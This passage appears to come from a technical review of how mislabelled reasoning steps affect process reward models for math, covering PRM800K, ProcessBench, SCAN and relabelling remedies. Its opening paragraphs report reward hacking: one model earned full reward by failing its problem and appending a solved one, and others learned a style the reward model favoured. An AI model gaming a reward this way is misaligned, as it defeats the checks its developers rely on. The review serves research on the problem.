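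Random mistakes can also harm reinforcement learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although 1 − m − f was 0.4 and the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

Training against PRMs has failed in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another case, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's solutions, which suggests that the model had partly learned a style that the PRM scored highly. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the rewards for individual steps rose as a model learned to edit videos, while its reward for the finished result fell.

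Wrong step labels may not have caused any of these failures, because a PRM can also give meaningless scores to text unlike anything in its training data. In *ScalePRM*, for example, a model earned full reward by failing the problem it was given and then adding a different problem that was already solved, which could work even if graders had labeled every step correctly.

### A first error marked in the wrong place

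Graders who agree that a solution is flawed often mark different steps as wrong, and each misplaced mark can produce several wrong labels. The table shows two ten-step solutions graded under OpenAI's rule that grading stops at the first step marked wrong.

| Step | Error in step 4, grader marks step 7 | Error in step 7, grader marks step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Labelled correct, rightly | Labelled correct, rightly |
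| 4 | Labelled correct, a miss | Labelled wrong, a false alarm |
| 5–6 | Labelled correct, although they may build on the error | No label |
| 7 | Labelled wrong, although the first error came earlier | No label, so the real error is lost |
| 8–10 | No label | No label |

A late mark therefore leaves the real error, and every step between it and the mark, labeled "correct". An early mark produces one false alarm and discards the rest of the solution. If a developer instead treats every step after the mark as wrong, an early mark mislabels every correct step from there up to the real error. In the second solution, steps 4, 5 and 6 would become false alarms.

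These mistakes aren't independent, because they come from one decision and affect neighbouring steps, so the formula for random noise underestimates the harm they do. A late mark also does more harm in some uses than in others. When the PRM scores the whole solution, it may still give a low score because of step 7, but when it guides a model one step at a time, it will let the model continue past step 4.

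The stopping rule also affects the labels on steps that follow an error. Because grading stops at the first error the grader finds, a step after a real error gets a label only if the grader missed that error. Many graders who miss an error will also accept the steps that build on it. The PRM therefore trains on few labelled examples of reasoning from a false result, and most of them may be labelled "correct".

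False alarms also leave the PRM with fewer labels for the later steps of long solutions. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per step, a grader reaches step 20 in 56% of correct solutions and step 45 in 26%. If the false alarms are random, losing these labels doesn't bias the rest.

### Showing graders the solutions that the PRM rates highest

A PRM's mistakes can also influence which solutions people grade next. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highest for grading, and retrained the PRM between rounds on all the data collected so far. If the answer really was wrong, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so a correct label would be especially useful.

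If graders can recognise the errors, this procedure corrects itself. The PRM approves a bad step, the ranking selects it for grading, and the new label trains the PRM to reject similar steps. But if the PRM approves an error because graders keep missing it, those graders are given more examples of the error they are worst at catching.

Suppose that 10% of flawed solutions misuse a theorem, which graders miss 95% of the time, and the other 90% contain slips, which graders miss 10% of the time. In a random sample, graders would miss 18.5% of the errors. But the PRM rates misused theorems highly, so solutions with this error might make up 80% of the flawed solutions it selects. Graders would then miss 78% of the errors, even though they were no worse at catching either kind.

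The PRM800K graders had some protection against missing an error completely, because they could usually tell from the correct answer when a solution contained one. A grader who looked again might find the real error, but could also blame a later step or a correct one, and so mark the first error in the wrong place.

This selection method can also give graders a disproportionate number of problems whose answer key is wrong. When the key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong but probably still gets a high score from the PRM. It is therefore very likely to be sent to a grader, who then has to find an error that doesn't exist.

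It is unclear how much any of this affected PRM800K. In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that selecting convincing wrong solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. However, their large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, so the estimate doesn't account for errors that people tend to miss.

They also tried retraining the PRM that selected the solutions as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better. A feedback loop like the one described here may explain this, since the large PRM had its own blind spots, but they did not test that explanation.

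## Experiments on noisy step labels and their remedies

The most direct way to measure how much graders' mistakes matter would be to flip or re-grade some human step labels, retrain the process reward model (PRM), and compare it with one trained on the original labels. No one seems to have published this experiment, and that is the main gap in the evidence. What we know about human noise comes from theory, from comparisons in which several things changed at once, and from a larger number of experiments on labels that a program computed.

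Computed labels depend on how often a language model reaches the right answer from a step, so they are too high when the model corrects an earlier mistake and too low when it fails to finish a sound solution. Human graders make mistakes when they overlook or misunderstand something in the step itself.

### The nearest evidence on human labels

The work closest to re-grading is the filter that Pala and colleagues applied to PRM800K, which removed negative labels when an AI model found nothing wrong with the step. Their PRM, trained on the remaining labels, averaged 65.2 on ProcessBench. An earlier PRM, built from the same base model and trained on PRM800K without the filter, averaged 56.5. (A ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the PRM finds the first error in flawed solutions, and how often it accepts clean ones. Pala and colleagues give the earlier PRM's average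 as 58.5, but the gains they report on the four problem sets fit 56.5.)

The filter may account for little of the nine-point gain. Pala and colleagues also trained their PRM to classify errors before scoring a step, and they stopped treating neutral steps as fully correct. They made all these changes at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner labels.

Uesato and colleagues cleaned their data by removing unreliable graders and any problem that graders had flagged as ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They give no result for a PRM trained on the uncleaned labels.

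Other studies compare human labels with automatic ones. On ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, the PRM they had trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, while the five other PRMs they tested scored between 26.6 and 42.1. It also did better on olympiad problems, although PRM800K covers only problems from the MATH dataset. These models are now old, and even then OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 when asked to find the errors.

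*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares sources of labels using one base model. Training on computed labels for 860,000 solutions produced a process reward model (PRM) that scored 40.1 on ProcessBench. Using an AI judge's labels for the same solutions raised the score to 46.5. Using PRM800K's human labels raised it to 56.5, with only 264,000 solutions.

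The order reversed when each PRM chose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on computed labels chose a solution with the correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. This test counts only final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution with a correct answer. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38% of such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 4% for a PRM trained on an older set of computed labels.

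Even with their mistakes, human labels were therefore better than the computed labels of the time for teaching a PRM to locate errors. No one knows how much better they would have been without the mistakes. Because PRM800K is public, researchers could find out by flipping 10% of the labels at random in one copy, flipping the same number in another copy but only on one kind of error, and testing the resulting PRMs on solutions that other experts had graded. Theory predicts that the concentrated flips would do more harm.

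### Putting the error in the wrong place

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, come closest to corrupting step labels on purpose. In each solution with a wrong answer, they marked one step as the first error, labelled every step before it correct, and labelled that step and every step after it wrong. The process reward model trained on these labels scored 40.7 on ProcessBench when a program searched for the first error, but only 23.5 when they chose the step at random.

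People do much better than random. In the physics pilot described earlier, annotators' marks fell within one step of each other 64% of the time, so the 17-point drop is probably close to a worst case for misplaced marks. In another version, the program looked for an error where the model's uncertainty had jumped, whether or not that error was the first, and the PRM scored 40.3. This suggests that a PRM can tolerate some misplacement, although it isn't clear how often the two searches chose different steps.

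A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues trained one by giving every step in a solution the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. The model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with its training labels. The researchers warn that this may be specific to grade-school problems.

### Noise-aware learning

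*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in computed labels by comparing them with human labels from PRM800K's test set. The two sets of labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models did no better than small ones specialised in mathematics.

Li and colleagues found that steps with very few successful continuations often behave like wrong steps with flipped labels, which is a reason to require more than one success before calling a step correct. But in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, raising the required number made PRMs worse, probably because models also tend to fail from correct steps when the problem is hard.

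Xie and colleagues instead look at why a continuation succeeded:

1. A model writes eight continuations from each step.
2. If a continuation reaches the right answer, an AI judge checks whether it did so by correcting the step in question. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure.
3. The program labels the step correct if at least one continuation still counts as a success, and the researchers train a PRM on these labels.
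4. The PRM scores its own training steps. Where a score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label.
5. The researchers retrain the PRM and repeat the relabelling, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

In one example, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on the uncorrected labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. A PRM trained on the judge's corrections gave it 42.6, and one trained after the relabelling gave it 35.8.

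The table gives the main results. The last column shows how often the solution that each PRM chose from eight had the right answer.

| Labels used for training | Locating errors (ProcessBench) | Choosing from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed labels, uncorrected | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After the judge's corrections and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

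Some of the published ProcessBench scores don't quite match the accuracies printed beside them, but the recalculated scores, about 31, 47 and 58, show the same pattern.

Correcting the labels helps a lot with locating errors, but for choosing solutions it mainly undoes the harm caused by the noisy labels. The model got 72.7% of problems right with a single solution, and using the PRM trained on uncorrected labels to choose among solutions gave a lower score than that. The fully corrected PRM barely beat taking the most common answer (75.8%), and it did worse than that method when a smaller model wrote the solutions. Xie and colleagues did not test whether any of their PRMs would work in reinforcement learning.

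### SCAN

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured noise against the expert labels in ProcessBench. When two common models wrote the continuations, 52% and 56% of the computed first-error labels were wrong. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the model could rarely solve. Labels that placed it too late were more common, at least on problems the model usually solved, because the model could often recover from the real error.

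Their remedy starts from the model's success rate on each problem, which they call its self-confidence:

1. The model attempts each problem 64 or 128 times, and the researchers keep only problems it solves fairly often.
2. Solutions with correct answers go into the training data with every step labelled correct, without further checks.
3. For solutions with wrong answers, the model writes eight continuations from each step until it reaches a step from which none succeeds. That step becomes the marked error.
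4. The two steps before the mark get soft labels between 0 and 1, and earlier steps keep the label "correct".

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capped at 1. Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time, but only two of eight continuations succeed from the step before the mark. The label is 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.31, which trains the PRM to give this step a low score. Without the division, sound steps would get low labels when the model is weak.

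These measures cut the noise to 29% and 19%. Ding and colleagues trained one PRM on 101,000 solutions labelled by a small model and another, SCAN-Pro, on 197,000 solutions labelled by three models. The first PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K, and SCAN-Pro scored 59.1. When choosing from eight solutions, SCAN-Pro was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the PRM800K model and 68.7% for taking the most common answer.

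Ding and colleagues conclude that their data can surpass human annotation. The averages hide a large difference in how the two PRMs behave, though:

| Problem set | First error found: PRM800K model | First error found: SCAN-Pro | Clean solutions accepted: PRM800K model | Clean solutions accepted: SCAN-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 72.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 58.6% | 90.1% | 73.6% |
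| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 44.2% | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 37.8% | 86.3% | 53.1% |

SCAN-Pro finds more errors than the PRM800K model on every test set, but it also rejects about half of the error-free olympiad-level solutions. Its overall score on OlympiadBench is therefore lower (45.9 compared with 50.7). Part of the difference may come from how strictly each PRM judges steps. When graders miss errors in the training data, the resulting PRM gives higher scores. Missed errors could therefore explain the PRM800K model's lenience, but so could other differences in the data.

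The comparison also favours SCAN in two ways. Models from the Qwen and Llama families generated both SCAN's training solutions and the solutions in ProcessBench, while OpenAI's models generated those in PRM800K. Ding and colleagues also used ProcessBench to study the noise and to test settings, such as how many steps before the marked step should get soft labels.

SCAN labels every step as correct when a solution reaches the correct answer, so it misses any flawed steps in those solutions. In a small check of 60 errors, the PRM found 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

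### Dropping contested items

The simplest remedy for noise in human labels is to keep only the steps on which graders agree. This assumes that agreement is good evidence of a correct label, which is not true of errors that graders usually miss.

If two graders each independently catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, each labels 5% of the obvious errors as correct. Among the obvious errors on which they agree, only 0.3% are labeled as correct. For subtle errors, the share labeled as correct rises from 80% for each grader to 94% where they agree, because when they agree about a subtle error, they have usually both missed it.

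Another possible objection to discarding contested items is that they are the hard cases, which are the most important to include in a PRM's training data and in a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding about 30% of the solutions may have biased ProcessBench in this way, but they reply that some of those solutions may have been too hard for the annotators to label reliably.

The reply is fairly convincing for training data. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* describes a filter that kept solutions only when computed labels and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. The filter discarded about 60% of the data, and the PRM trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. But SCAN also drops hard problems, and it lost its advantage over PRM800K on olympiad-level problems.

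The reply is much weaker for a benchmark, where leaving out the hardest cases makes every PRM look better than it is. It is better to send contested solutions to a more qualified grader first and to publish how many remain unresolved.

### Soft labels and weighted graders

If three of five graders accept a step, a developer can give it a soft label of 0.6 instead of "correct". This has the same effect on the training loss as using all five labels separately, so the PRM learns to predict the share of graders who accept such steps. Soft labels preserve information that a majority vote discards, but they can't correct a mistake that most graders make. A developer who uses them also assumes that a split vote means the step is doubtful, when it may only mean that some graders had a stricter standard.

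No published PRM seems to have used soft labels from several human graders. When labels were computed, soft and hard ones performed about equally before the agreement filter, and hard ones were clearly better after it. That result probably doesn't apply to human labels, because a computed soft label measures the chance of finishing the problem and is below 1 for many correct steps.

Labels can also be computed by weighting graders by reliability, as the Dawid–Skene method does. In the earlier example, where only Anna, the most accurate of three graders, flags a step, the method gives a 66% probability that the step is wrong. The training label would then be 0.34, whereas a majority vote would give 1. The method assumes that graders err independently and that each grader's error rates are the same on every kind of step. Uesato and colleagues used a cruder version when they removed four graders,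 in effect giving them a weight of zero.

### Tolerance around the marked step

SCAN softens the labels near the marked error, assuming that the real error is close by. This could also suit human marks, which are often a step or two off. But SCAN softens only the labels before the mark, because computed marks tend to come late. A person may also mark the error too early, and if grading stops there, the later steps have no labels to soften.

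A project could set soft labels from its own data. If experts re-grade a sample and find that 20% of marks are one step late, the step before each mark could get a label of 0.8. This weakens the contrast between the last good step and the first bad one, which is often what the PRM most needs to learn. Ding and colleagues found that softening two steps worked better than softening none or all.

### Re-grading where the model and the label conflict

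A trained PRM can also be used to find labels that are probably wrong. Xie and colleagues automatically replaced a label with the PRM's score when the two strongly conflicted, assuming that the label was usually wrong in such cases. Whether this works depends on how often graders miss the kind of error involved.

Suppose graders miss 30% of arithmetic slips, and the PRM has learned to score every slip 0.30. With a threshold of 0.3, the relabelling changes each missed slip's label from 1 to 0.30 and leaves the correct labels at 0. The average label for slips falls from 0.30 to 0.09, so the next PRM's scores for slips will be much closer to the true value of 0.

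Suppose the same graders miss 95% of misused theorems, which the PRM scores 0.95. The missed errors keep their label of 1, and the labels of the few that graders caught change from 0 to 0.95. The average label rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, which removes almost all the evidence that these steps are wrong.

Having a person re-grade the conflicts avoids this if the person can recognise the error and doesn't see the original label first. It still can't find mistakes that the PRM and the graders both make.

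Such a search can miss most of the wrong labels, as a study of image labels found. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and had people check them. Experts who reviewed a sample judged about 41% of the flagged labels wrong, but also 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, they accounted for most of the wrong labels.

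### Errors in the labels used for testing

Wrong labels also distort the tests that researchers use to compare PRMs. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect PRM scores only 90%. When a PRM's own mistakes are independent of the label errors, one with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of:

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

A PRM that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better PRM still scores higher.

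A worse PRM can outscore a better one if it has learned the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test. If 10 of 100 steps are mislabelled, a PRM that judges those 10 correctly but makes 10 mistakes elsewhere has a true accuracy of 90% and a measured accuracy of 80%. Another PRM that repeats all 10 labelling mistakes and makes five others has a true accuracy of 85% but a measured accuracy of 95%. A perfect PRM would score 90% on this test, so any PRM that scores higher must have reproduced some of the label errors.

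Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern in image recognition. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model ranked first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected ones, and the model ranked last rose to first.

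Northcutt and colleagues also calculated how the models would compare if label errors were more common. If about 9% of images were mislabelled, rather than 2.9%, the small model ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the corrected labels came from suggestions by one of the models in the comparison.

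Uesato and colleagues' results show that the number of raters who must flag a solution can change which model ranks higher. When a solution with a correct answer counted as flawed only if both raters flagged it, a model trained with rewards for correct answers had an error rate of 2.1%, and one trained to imitate human solutions had 4.8%. When one flag was enough, the order reversed, with rates of 22.8% and 18.0%. With 200 solutions per model, chance could explain part of either gap.

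Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may still contain wrong labels, particularly for olympiad problems. Wrong labels mattered little when most PRMs scored below 60, but they could account for much of the apparent error of models that score close to 90 or higher. Experts could start by re-grading the solutions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the label.
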